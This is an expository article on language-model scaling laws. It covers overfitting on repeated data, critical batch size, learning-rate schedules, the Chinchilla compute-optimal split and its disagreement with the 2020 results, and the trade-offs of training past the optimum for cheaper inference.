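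The size of that penalty depends on the training recipe, and the 2020 dropout rate was untuned. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) studied repeated text using weight decay instead of dropout. Weight decay pulls the parameters towards zero during training, and using ten times the standard amount reduced their estimate of the overfitting penalty by about 70%. If the 2020 penalty could be cut by as much, the factor of 5,000 would drop to around 1,500. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) models the lowest loss that a tuned recipe can reach for each combination of model size and number of distinct tokens, rather than relying on one fixed recipe.

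The exponent of 0.74 may not be universal either. Bryant and Liu replaced the single ratio with a separate overfitting term, proportional to N^γ/D^δ, where γ and δ are independent exponents (δ here is not the penalty above). On a public set of language-model runs, most of which repeated their data, they estimated γ at 0.79 and δ at 0.85. Keeping that term constant would take about 7 times the data for 8 times the parameters, though the uncertainty is wide enough to include the 2020 figure. In their own experiment with short children's stories, γ was only 0.03, so the term hardly depended on model size. Their equation also allows the loss to rise with model size on a fixed dataset, which the 2020 equation rules out.

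### Why the threshold is not a guide to spending compute

The threshold is the number of distinct tokens a model needs if it is going to train until it has almost converged. Compute depends on the number of tokens processed, T, which isn't in the equation, so two runs with the same N and D can use very different amounts of compute. Kaplan and colleagues warned that following the threshold would not usually be the most efficient use of compute.

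One reason is that the last part of training reduces the loss only slightly for the compute it uses. By their calculation, an efficient run stops when the loss is still about 10% above its converged value. Such a run uses a model with 2.7 times the parameters of one trained to within 2% of convergence, but reaches the same loss with 65% less compute. A 2% data penalty at convergence matters much less when a run stops this early.

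In the 2020 analysis, the most efficient model size grows with compute as C^0.73, so the data threshold grows as C^0.54, while the number of tokens an efficient run processes grows only as C^0.26. At 1,000 petaflop/s-days, the formulas give a model of about 200 billion parameters that processes about 240 billion tokens, compared with a threshold of 1.2 trillion for a model of that size.

The Chinchilla study later revised the efficient allocation to about 20 tokens per parameter, or 4 trillion tokens for the same 200 billion parameters. That is more than three times the threshold, whereas the earlier estimate was well below it. Choosing between the two estimates requires an equation that includes the length of training.

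## What happens when training steps or batch size are the limit?

A large model with plenty of text still predicts badly if its training is too short. Training steps have to run one after another, but a larger batch makes each step more useful. Beyond a certain size, increasing the batch further mostly wastes data and compute.

### The learning-curve law

For models partway through training, with no shortage of data, Kaplan and colleagues fitted

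L(N, S) = (N_c/N)^α_N + (S_c/S_min)^α_S,

where α_N = 0.077, α_S = 0.76, N_c = 6.5 × 10¹³ parameters and S_c = 2,100 steps. The first term is the parameter law again, the loss that the model would approach if training never ended. The second term is the extra loss from stopping sooner. S_min is the smallest number of steps in which the model could have reached the same loss, which would take very large batches. It puts runs with different batch sizes on one scale.

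| Minimum steps | Extra loss | Loss with 1 billion parameters | Loss with 10 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.305 | 2.65 | 2.27 |
| 100,000 | 0.053 | 2.40 | 2.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.009 | 2.36 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.35 | 1.97 |

Training for ten times as many steps removes 83% of the extra loss. At 10,000 steps, the smaller model is limited slightly more by steps than by parameters. At 100,000 steps, adding 1% more parameters lowers its loss about 4.5 times as much as adding 1% more steps. The larger model, which is outside the range of the experiments, reaches a lower loss after 10,000 steps than the smaller one ever will.

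The step term doesn't contain N, so models of every size have the same extra loss after the same number of minimum steps. Researchers can therefore use the early part of a long run to predict roughly its final loss. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the exponent reflects the curvature of the loss along different directions in parameter space, and that the pattern of curvature is much the same at all model sizes. They left out the warmup when fitting the equation, which fits poorly very early in training.

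### Gradient noise and the critical batch size

At each training step, the computer estimates the gradient, which lists how the loss changes with each parameter. Computing the gradient exactly would require all the text there is, so the computer averages over a batch of B examples. The variance of this estimate is proportional to 1/B.

*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) explains when this noise matters. When the batch is small, the gradient estimate is mostly noise, and doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per step. Very large batches all give almost the same gradient, so doubling the batch size doubles the computation per step for almost no gain.

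Let G be the true gradient, H the matrix of curvatures and Σ the covariance of the gradients from single examples. A step of size ε along the estimated gradient changes the loss, on average, by

−ε|G|² + ½ε²(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first part is progress downhill. The second is the cost of overshooting, and noise adds to it. With the best choice of ε, the loss falls by

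ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B), where B_noise = tr(HΣ) / GᵀHG.

B_noise is the gradient noise scale, the batch size at which each step makes half the greatest possible progress. Because H is expensive to compute, McCandlish and colleagues usually measured tr(Σ)/|G|² instead. The two quantities are equal only if the curvature is the same in every direction, which they called unrealistic, but in practice the two usually differed by a small factor.

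Averaging over a whole run gives a relation between the steps S and the tokens T that a model needs to reach a given loss:

(S/S_min − 1)(T/T_min − 1) = 1.

The original has E, for examples processed, in place of T. T_min is the fewest tokens that would do, which takes very small batches. The critical batch size is B_crit = T_min/S_min, and since T = B × S,

S = S_min(1 + B_crit/B),

T = T_min(1 + B/B_crit).

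A run at the critical batch size needs twice the minimum steps and twice the minimum tokens. A batch ten times larger needs only 1.1 times the minimum steps but 11 times the minimum tokens. Compared with the critical size, it takes 45% fewer steps but uses 5.5 times the compute. A batch a tenth of the critical size instead needs 11 times the minimum steps.

McCandlish and colleagues compared these predictions with full training runs on tasks ranging from digit recognition to video games. The critical batch size ranged from 20 images, for a small network that compresses pictures of house numbers, to at least 10 million observations, for the game Dota 2. The noise scale predicted the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten. Both quantities typically rose during training, because the gradient shrinks as the loss falls while the noise stays roughly the same.

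For transformers, Kaplan and colleagues found that the critical size depended on the loss and not directly on the size of the model:

B_crit = 2 × 10⁸ / L^(1/0.21) tokens.

The critical batch size, above which larger batches bring diminishing returns, doubles with every 13% fall in the loss, from about 1.1 million tokens at a loss of 3 to 3.1 million at 2.4. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" used a standard batch of only 524,288 tokens, so its runs used data efficiently but took many steps. The paper's formulas predict that a model with 1 billion parameters reaches a loss of 2.45 after the standard 250,000 steps, which are equivalent to about 40,000 steps at a batch size far above the critical one.

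### When to stop training

The learning-curve law explains why an efficient run stops at about 10% above the converged loss. With a fixed amount of compute and a fixed batch size, a model that is 1% larger can take about 1% fewer steps. The parameter term then falls by 0.077% and the step term rises by 0.76%. At the best model size, the two changes cancel:

0.077 × parameter term = 0.76 × step term.

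The step term is therefore 0.077/0.76, or about 10%, of the parameter term. If it is smaller than that, a larger model trained for fewer steps would have reached a lower loss with the same compute. The result still holds if the batch size follows B_crit, because B_crit depends on the loss, and a small change in N at the best model size leaves the loss unchanged.

For example, a model with 1 billion parameters needs 100,000 minimum steps to reach a loss of 2.40, which is about 2% above its converged loss. A model with 2.6 billion parameters would converge to 2.18, and it reaches 2.40 after about 15,000 minimum steps. Each step of the larger model takes 2.6 times as much compute, but the whole run takes 60% less.

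By the same equations, a developer who wants to finish training sooner can use a model 2.2 times the efficient size, which reaches the target in 45% fewer steps but uses 20% more compute. The 10% rule depends on the ratio of two fitted exponents and on a scaling law with no irreducible loss, so other fits give different stopping points.

When data are limited, overfitting sets the stopping point instead. Kaplan and colleagues estimated it by assuming that a run on a small dataset follows the unlimited-data curve until it reaches some step, S_stop, and then stops improving. The harm from limited data would then equal the harm from ending an unlimited-data run at S_stop. Setting the step term equal to L(N, D) − L(N, ∞) gives

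S_stop ≳ S_c / [L(N, D) − L(N, ∞)]^(1/α_S).

This is a lower bound because the held-out loss falls more slowly on a small dataset, so it takes longer to reach its lowest point. For 1 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens, the joint equation for N and D gives a gap of 0.10 nats, and the bound is about 43,000 minimum steps. With 1 billion tokens, the gap is 0.48 nats and the bound drops to about 5,600. The bound is in minimum steps, so a run with small batches would take more actual steps.

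### Does the critical batch size follow the model or the data?

A larger model usually trains on more text and reaches a lower loss, so an ordinary series of runs can't show which of these raises the critical batch size. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, varied them separately, using models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They defined the critical batch size as the size at which a run needs 20% more steps than it would if doubling the batch size always halved the steps.

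When the model and the data grew together, the critical batch size rose with parameter count N as N^0.47, or 39% per doubling. It rose only as N^0.087, or 6% per doubling, when every model trained on about 3 billion tokens. Training one 302-million-parameter model on more text raised it about as much as growing the model and the data together. So the critical batch size depends far more on the amount of training data than on model size.

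Under the 2020 formula, a larger model should have a clearly larger critical batch size, because it reaches a lower loss on the same text, but Zhang and colleagues found almost no change. They point out that very wide networks, suitably set up, all follow nearly the same path through training, so extra width eventually stops mattering. For linear regression, a much simpler problem, they proved that the critical batch size can grow as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent below one half when noise is the main source of error.

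*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives their result as a batch size of 22.91 × T^0.47 tokens, where T is the number of training tokens. Every batch in its experiments was at least 20% smaller than that. The formula gives about 0.4 million tokens for a run of 1 billion tokens and 4 million for one of 150 billion.

Other training methods may allow larger batches. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports runs of 10.4 billion tokens with batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens, retuning the learning rate for each batch size. The best losses differed by at most about 0.004, though the formula puts the critical batch size at 1.2 million tokens. The two tests also use different criteria, as this one compares final losses and the other counts steps to a target.

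In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), Merrill, Arora and colleagues measured how the critical batch size changes within a training run. They took saved copies of OLMo, an open language model with versions of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They continued training each copy for 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes, multiplying the learning rate by √k when they multiplied the batch size by k. They defined the critical batch size as the largest one whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the losses for smaller ones.

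The critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. The two model sizes gave similar curves, which supports Zhang and colleagues. The simple noise scale was too low by several orders of magnitude. Its derivation assumes plain gradient descent, while language models train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) therefore uses the noise scale to explain intuitively why large batches stop helping, not to calculate the critical batch size.

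If the critical size is small at first, a developer can start with small batches and enlarge them later. Merrill and colleagues tried this over 608 billion tokens, followed by 50 billion with a falling learning rate:

| Batch, in documents | Steps saved | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 throughout | 0% | 2.549 |
| 1,024, then 2,048, then 4,096 | 43% | 2.543 |
| 4,096 throughout | 75% | 2.551 |

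The growing batch saved many steps without raising the loss. But the largest fixed batch saved far more steps and raised the loss by only 0.002 nats, so a developer short of time might well prefer it. The differences in loss are small for a comparison of single runs, and on text from question-answering tests the small batch did slightly better than the growing one.

### Are small batches always best for data?

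In the 2018 relation, T always rises with B, so the smallest batch would use data best. Experiments with AdamW, the usual version of Adam for language models, contradict this. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, proposed an equation with separate terms for batch size and steps:

L = E + a/N^α + b/B^β + c/S^γ.

For a fixed number of tokens, a larger batch shrinks the third term but leaves fewer steps, which enlarges the fourth. The best compromise is

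B = [βb/(γc)]^(1/(β+γ)) × T^(γ/(β+γ)),

which doesn't depend on N. On 246 training runs this came to 0.67 × T^0.566, or about 0.3 million tokens for a run of 10 billion and 4 million for a run of a trillion. At the best batch size, the two terms combine into a single power of T, and the equation becomes the additive law in parameters and tokens. Schaipp recovered nearly the same rule from 28% of the runs, with only two batch sizes for each combination of model and data. The fit also put the irreducible loss close to zero, which can't be right for language, so the equation is more trustworthy on batch size than on the floor.

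Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, found a similar conflict in models with 122 million to 1 billion parameters. Early in training, small batches needed fewer tokens to reach a given loss, but later larger batches needed fewer. Each target loss had a minimum batch size, below which runs never reached it, and a best batch size, which reached it with the fewest tokens. Both sizes rose as the target loss fell. However, every run used the same constant learning rate, with batches from 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens, whereas the 2018 theory assumes the best learning rate for each batch size. This reversal may therefore be due to the learning rate as much as to the batch size.

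### Plateaus that disappear when the learning rate falls

A high learning rate moves the parameters quickly, but it also makes them bounce around the path of lowest loss. *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (Tissue, Wang and Wang, 2024) compares this to going down a slide while swinging from one wall to the other. Lowering the rate, known as annealing, reduces the bouncing, so the loss drops even if the parameters hardly move further along the path.

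They described the whole loss curve by

L = L₀ + a/R^α − cQ.

R is the sum of the learning rates at all steps so far, a rough measure of how far the parameters have moved. Q measures how much the rate has come down. Each reduction takes effect gradually, over roughly a thousand steps in their setting, because the loss responds to a change in the rate with a delay. For a model with 594 million parameters and a peak rate of 0.0002, fitting two runs of 20,000 steps gave

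L = 2.628 + 0.429/R^0.55 − 0.411Q.

If the learning rate stays at its peak, this formula gives a loss of 2.75 after 50,000 steps and 2.74 after 60,000, which looks like a plateau. If the rate instead falls steadily to zero over those last 10,000 steps, the loss ends at 2.67. The constant-rate run would need around 360,000 steps to get that low. Both runs use the same model and dataset, so neither of these caused the plateau.

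Tissue and colleagues used the formula to predict the loss in runs of 60,000 steps under schedules it had not been fitted to. The average error was about 0.2%, or around 0.005 nats, which is far less than the drop in this example.

Lowering the learning rate too soon has a downside, because R then grows more slowly. A cosine schedule, which lowers the rate smoothly to zero, halves R compared with a constant rate. Over 20,000 steps, the formula gives almost the same final loss for both.

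*A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) also starts from a power law in R. In this version, the benefit of each reduction in the learning rate builds up along a further power law and then saturates. Luo, Wen and colleagues fitted the law to at most three runs and used it to search for a better schedule. The schedule they found holds the learning rate constant for a long stretch and then lowers it, much like the warmup-stable-decay schedule that many developers now use. When a model with 400 million parameters was trained on 12 billion tokens, the new schedule beat both the cosine schedule and a tuned warmup-stable-decay schedule.

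Kaplan and colleagues called the choice of learning rate schedule "mostly irrelevant", provided that the sum of the learning rates was large enough and the final rate was close to zero. These conditions match R and Q quite well. Their test used a model with only 3 million parameters, and repeated runs differed by about 0.05 nats, which would hide many of the differences that later teams measured.

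Their statement also concerns final losses. Partway through a cosine schedule the learning rate is still high, so the loss at that point differs from the loss a shorter run would reach with its own complete schedule. The 2020 learning-curve law was fitted to such intermediate points, which became part of the dispute over how to divide compute between model size and data.

### Loss curves with a common shape

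*Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) derives the effect of the learning rate from gradient noise. Late in training, the noise adds about ¼ × η × tr(Σ_B) to the loss, where η is the learning rate and Σ_B is the covariance of the batch gradient. Halving the learning rate roughly halves this extra loss, and so does doubling the batch size, which halves Σ_B. This would explain the crossing curves of Zhou and colleagues, because at the same learning rate, small batches leave more noise and their loss flattens at a higher level.

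Qiu and colleagues predicted loss curves under several other learning-rate schedules using runs at a constant learning rate, measurements of the noise and a single fitted constant. They also compared models of different sizes, each trained for the length that makes best use of its compute. They subtracted the estimated irreducible loss from each model's loss curve, then rescaled the curve so that the final loss and the total compute were both 1. The resulting curves were almost identical. When the learning rate declined to zero, curves from models of different sizes differed less than curves from repeated runs of the same model.

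The balance behind the 10% rule explains the match for constant rates. Suppose the reducible loss is t^−μ + N^−ν after t tokens, in suitable units. The most efficient run ends when the token term is r = ν/μ times the parameter term. At a fraction x of the way through, its reducible loss relative to the final value is

(r × x^−μ + 1)/(r + 1),

and N has dropped out. Under the 2020 exponents, with steps in place of tokens, a run of any size would be about 6% above its final loss at the halfway point.

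A curve that departs from the common shape can be a sign of a badly chosen setting. When Qiu and colleagues made training length grow as N^1.2 instead of the efficient N^1.02 for models trained on chess games, the final losses were only slightly worse, but the curves no longer matched. The transformers had about 10 to 80 million parameters and trained on chess or small generated images, so the method still needs testing on large language models.

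## How should a fixed amount of compute be divided between model and data?

Training a model with N parameters on T tokens takes about 6NT operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can enlarge the model only by training it on fewer tokens. A budget of 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations can train a model with 500 million parameters on 40 billion tokens, 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, or 2 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens. If the model is very small, it can't make full use of all the text the budget allows, and if it is very large, training ends before it has learned much. The compute-optimal split, which gives the lowest loss for the budget, lies between these extremes. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) treats this choice as the core of the subject.

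### The answers of 2020 and 2022

Under the 2020 allocation, model size grows as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens only as C^0.27. The Chinchilla study, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), found that both should grow roughly as C^0.5. In both cases the exponents add up to 1, because compute C is proportional to model size times the number of tokens.

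| Growth in compute | Parameters (2020) | Tokens (2020) | Parameters and tokens, each (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 155 times | 6.5 times | 32 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 24,000 times | 42 times | 1,000 times |

The 2020 answer influenced how developers built large models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion, but each trained on about 300 billion tokens. That is 0.5 to 1.7 tokens per parameter, while the Chinchilla study recommends about 20. By its estimates, a model the size of GPT-3 should train on 3.7 trillion tokens, which would take about 12 times GPT-3's compute.

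### Chinchilla's three methods

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, ranging from under 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and data.

One method compared training curves to find the best model size for each amount of compute. The team trained each model size four times, lowering the learning rate to a tenth of its peak over schedules whose lengths differed by up to a factor of 16. For each of 1,500 amounts of compute, they recorded the size of the model with the lowest loss and the number of tokens it had processed. In power laws fitted to these points, parameters and tokens both grew as compute to the power 0.50. Every lowest-loss point fell in the last 15% of its run, so a run did best when its learning-rate schedule was about as long as its training.

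Another method compared only finished runs. The team chose nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ operations and spent each budget on models of many sizes. For each budget, the final loss was higher for the smallest and largest models, so plotting it against model size gives a curve whose minimum marks the best size. The best number of parameters grew as compute to the power 0.49, and the best number of tokens as compute to the power 0.51. This is the most direct of the methods because it assumes only that each loss curve is a parabola near its minimum.

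The remaining method fitted one equation to the final losses of all the runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

This is the additive equation of Rosenfeld and colleagues, with a parameter term and a data term added to the irreducible loss. No run completed a full epoch, so D is both the number of distinct tokens and the number processed, and C ≈ 6ND. This fit gave exponents of 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for tokens. By this fit, the best model for Gopher's compute would have 40 billion parameters, compared with about 70 billion by the other methods.

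### Chinchilla against Gopher

To test the prediction, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training Chinchilla took about the same compute as training Gopher, but Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and was trained on more than four times as much text.

Chinchilla took much less compute to run than Gopher and predicted text better on every part of the Pile, a large collection of text from many sources. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%, and it did worse in only four subjects. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of varied language tests, it averaged 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4%.

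The comparison is convincing, but the two models differed in more than size and amount of training text. Chinchilla was trained with the AdamW optimiser, which Hoffmann and colleagues found lowers the loss by itself, while Gopher was trained with plain Adam. The mixtures of training text were also slightly different. Because Chinchilla was trained on more text, more of the test passages may have been in its training data, so the team put more weight on the exam questions than on the Pile. They had no other pair of large runs to compare.

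### Deriving the optimum

The optimum follows from the same kind of balance as the 10% rule for stopping a run. If the model grows by 1% on a fixed budget, the parameter term falls by α per cent of itself and the data term rises by β per cent of itself. At the best split, these changes cancel:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

If the left side is larger, a bigger model trained on less text would do better, and if the right side is larger, a smaller model trained on more text would. Putting D = C/(6N) into this condition and solving for N gives

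N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)),

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)),

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). So the two exponents in the loss equation decide how the budget should be shared as it grows. If α and β are equal, parameters and tokens both grow as C^0.5 and the number of tokens per parameter never changes. If β is the larger, as in the refit below, parameters should grow slightly faster, because the data term shrinks more for each doubling.

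The constants from the original fit are a poor guide to dividing compute. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Chinchilla Scaling* that they imply about 70 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, which was trained on 20. The published ranges for the exponents were also far too narrow. One ran from 0.454 to 0.455, a precision that would have required around 600,000 training runs. The team, at the research group Epoch AI, didn't have the original measurements, so they recovered 240 of them from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each dot.

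Their fit to the recovered data was clearly better. After they published it, the Chinchilla team traced the problem to its own fitting program, which had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. This made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it had found the best fit. The Chinchilla paper also rounded the fitted β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by 13% at 100 billion tokens.

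The refitted equation is

L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366.

With 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the parameter term is 0.357 and the data term is 0.356, for a loss of 2.53 nats. Multiplying each term by its exponent gives 0.124 and 0.130. These products are equal at the optimum, so this split is very close to it. The exact optimum for the same compute is a model with 940 million parameters and 23 tokens per parameter, which lowers the loss by only 0.0002 nats.

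Doubling the model to 2 billion parameters, with the same 20 billion tokens, cuts the parameter term to 0.281 and the loss by 0.077 nats. This also doubles the compute. Had the developer divided the extra compute between model and data, the loss would have fallen by 0.083, which is hardly any better. The difference grows if the developer keeps enlarging only the model:

| Compute, relative to the first row | Loss if only the model grows | Loss with the best split |
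|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.530 | 2.530 |
| 2 | 2.454 | 2.447 |
| 4 | 2.393 | 2.374 |
| 8 | 2.346 | 2.309 |
| 16 | 2.309 | 2.252 |
| Unlimited | 2.173 | 1.817 |

Increasing compute 16-fold by adding only parameters lowers the loss to 2.309. The best split between parameters and data reaches the same loss with an 8-fold increase. In the left-hand column, the data term stays at 0.356 and makes up a growing share of the reducible loss.

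With the best split, the reducible loss falls as a power of compute, with the exponent of 0.178 given earlier. Each doubling of compute therefore removes about 12% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 49 times as much compute.

The same equation shows how much compute the 2020 rule wastes. Suppose we again start from 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, and increase compute by a factor of 1,000. Growing the model as C^0.73 leads to 155 billion parameters and 129 billion tokens, with a loss of 2.059 nats. Growing model and data equally leads to 32 billion parameters and 632 billion tokens, with a loss of 2.025. The difference in loss is small, but the best split would have reached 2.059 with less than half the compute. Gopher's parameter term is 0.05 and its data term is 0.13, so the shortage of training text accounted for most of its reducible loss. By this equation,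 an optimal run would have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with the 2020 team to the learning-rate schedule. That team had used losses from partway through one long schedule, which made short runs look worse than they were. Later experiments showed that this explains little of the disagreement.

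Pearce and Song found that one cause was the 2020 team's choice to count only non-embedding parameters. In a transformer of fixed proportions, the number of parameters in the embedding table grows in proportion to the width, while the number in the layers grows with the cube of the width. When a model is so small that the table holds nearly all its parameters, multiplying the non-embedding parameters by eight only roughly doubles the total. So if the best total size grows as C^0.5, the best non-embedding size appears to grow much faster. This distortion disappears in large models, but many of the 2020 models were small.

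They checked this with the artificial training curves described earlier. The best model size grew with an exponent of 0.78 using Epoch AI's constants and 0.74 using the original ones, close to the 0.73 reported in 2020. They also trained five very small networks, with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters. These runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

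Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 procedure with over 900 training runs and corrected it one step at a time. They trained models with between 5 million and 901 million parameters on two collections of web text, RefinedWeb and OpenWebText2. OpenWebText2 resembles WebText2, which the original experiments used.

| Version of the experiment | Exponent for model size, RefinedWeb | Exponent for model size, OpenWebText2 |
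|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 method | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Compute of the output layer included | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Warmup shortened as well | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning rate decaying over each run as well | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Settings tuned for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The long warmup raised the exponent because small models had to train on more tokens than was efficient to finish it. Once budgets were large enough to finish the warmup, the best number of tokens rose only slowly, so it seemed best to use nearly all the extra compute for a larger model. The fixed batch size was also a problem because it left the best small runs with only a few hundred steps.

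Adding learning-rate decay changed the exponent by only 0.03, and the exponent in the last row of the table reaches 0.5 without decay. This is strong evidence that the schedule is not the main cause. Decay lowers the loss but hardly affects which model size is best.

The reproduction starts near 0.85 rather than 0.73 because it corresponds to the 2020 paper's raw estimate, which was 0.88. Kaplan and colleagues knew their batches were too large for short runs, and correcting for this lowered their estimate to 0.73. Porian and colleagues imitated the correction by keeping their own tuned settings but restoring the long warmup and the undercounted compute, and got 0.72. So the 2020 team had already dealt with most of the batch-size problem, and the remaining gap between 0.73 and 0.5 came from the output layer and the warmup.

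The two explanations differ on how much the warmup matters. Pearce and Song get an exponent of about 0.75 from parameter counting and small scale alone. Porian and colleagues used around a thousand times more compute and needed the warmup as well, so their account is probably more complete for models of the size that mattered in 2020. One possible weakness is that they tuned their settings at 20 tokens per parameter, which might favour that ratio, though they checked for this effect and concluded it was probably small. Both teams agree that the Chinchilla exponent is about right. With every correction in place, Porian and colleagues' tuned models on RefinedWeb had between 14 and 16 tokens per parameter at all budgets, whereas in the reproduction the number fell from over 1,500 at the smallest budgets to 8 at the largest.

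### How certain is the figure of 20?

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter is well supported near the scale of the experiments and much less certain beyond it. If the best model size grows with compute C as C^a, the number of tokens per parameter grows as C^(1−2a). Changing the exponent a by 0.02 therefore changes the ratio by a factor of about 1.6 when compute grows by a factor of 100,000. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate a at 0.513, with a standard error of nearly 0.02. They find the data compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at 10²⁶ operations or more.

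With 10²⁶ operations, a ratio of 4 tokens per parameter means a model with about 2 trillion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens. A ratio of 40 means about 650 billion parameters and 26 trillion tokens. Despite these differences, the two models would have similar losses. Under the refitted equation, the best ratio at this scale is 16. Choosing 4 instead would raise the loss by about 0.002 nats, and making up the difference would take 19% more compute. Choosing 40 would require less than half as much extra compute. The loss curve is flat near the optimum, so moderate errors in the ratio raise the loss only slightly, although 19% more compute still costs a lot of money for the largest training runs.

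Another concern is that the Chinchilla paper's parameter counts are ambiguous. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) recalculated the sizes of the 50 models in its main list from their published width, depth and other dimensions. The standard formula disagreed with the reported size of every model, by 7.4% on average and by as much as 15.2%. A modified formula, which counts five attention matrices per layer instead of the usual four, matched 44 of the 50. The main result held whichever count they used. The best ratio stayed at around 20 tokens per parameter and fell by only 0.6 to 1.2 for each tenfold increase in compute.

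They then distorted the counts on purpose to see how wrong they would have to be to matter:

- Multiplying every count by the same number changed the best ratio but left it constant across budgets.
- Adding random noise mostly widened the uncertainty.
- Adding or subtracting the same number of parameters from every model made the ratio rise or fall with compute, because a fixed amount is a large share of a small model and a small share of a large one.
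- Exaggerating or compressing the differences between small and large models also made the ratio drift.

Subtracting a constant, like leaving out the embedding table, makes larger budgets appear to need fewer tokens per parameter. Pearce and Song identified this mistake in the 2020 results. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can still rely on the Chinchilla rule. Their tests show that the rule holds despite sizeable counting errors, but because they re-analysed the original runs, they can't tell whether it holds for other text or other model designs.

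The evidence is mixed on whether the best split depends on the training data or the model's design. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their second method on C4, a filtered scrape of the web, and on computer code, and again found that parameters and tokens should grow about equally. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, found that on OpenWebText2 the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.578. It attributed this to the quality of the text, arguing that better text favours larger models. Porian and colleagues got an exponent of 0.52 on the same collection. They suspect that DeepSeek's runs were long enough to repeat some of the data, which would make extra training less valuable. The MiniCPM team, which developed a family of small models, found that well over 20 tokens per parameter was best and credited improvements in model design. But Porian and colleagues used most of the same improvements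 and still got a result close to Chinchilla's.

It also may be that no single power law is exactly right. At the largest budgets in the Chinchilla experiments, the best model size grew slightly more slowly than a power law would predict, so Hoffmann and colleagues thought they might still be overestimating the best size for very large models. When Besiroglu and colleagues fitted their equation, they left out the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter, all below 0.4, because their losses were far higher than the equation predicted. Including those runs moved the best ratio only to 25.6.

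### Training past the optimum

Many developers now deliberately depart from the compute-optimal split, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute but doesn't account for running the model afterwards. A model takes about 2N operations for every token it reads or writes, so a smaller model needs less compute to run. It also needs less memory. If a model is going to serve millions of people, training a smaller one for much longer can be worthwhile. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) calls such models inference-optimal, where inference means running a trained model.

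The refitted equation gives an idea of the price. Each model in the following table would have the same loss as Chinchilla, 1.974 nats.

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute, relative to Chinchilla | Compute per token in use, relative to Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 billion | 2.1 trillion | 42 | 1.06 | 0.71 |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 1.30 | 0.50 |
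| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 1,680 | 5.2 | 0.25 |

The first reductions in size add little training compute relative to what they save in use. A model with 50 billion parameters takes only 6% more compute to train than Chinchilla, and 29% less for every later use. Halving the size of Chinchilla takes 30% more training compute, or about 1.8 × 10²³ operations, and saves 70 billion operations on each token in use. The total saving exceeds the extra training compute once the model has processed about 2.5 trillion tokens for its users. Halving the size again quadruples training compute, because the parameter term alone now accounts for most of the permitted loss. The model must then process about 66 trillion tokens before the further saving offsets the additional training compute.

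A model below a certain size can't match Chinchilla's loss, however much text it is trained on. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the equation gives a loss of 1.99 even with unlimited text, which is higher than Chinchilla's.

A developer might still prefer the 8-billion-parameter model despite its higher loss. Chinchilla's compute would train it on about 12 trillion tokens, or roughly 1,500 per parameter, to a loss of 2.025, which is 0.05 nats worse than Chinchilla's. A compute-optimal run could reach the same loss with about a fifth of the training compute, but its model would have 33 billion parameters and take four times as much compute to run. These calculations apply the additive equation far from the balanced runs where it fits best, so the rows with very high ratios are rough.

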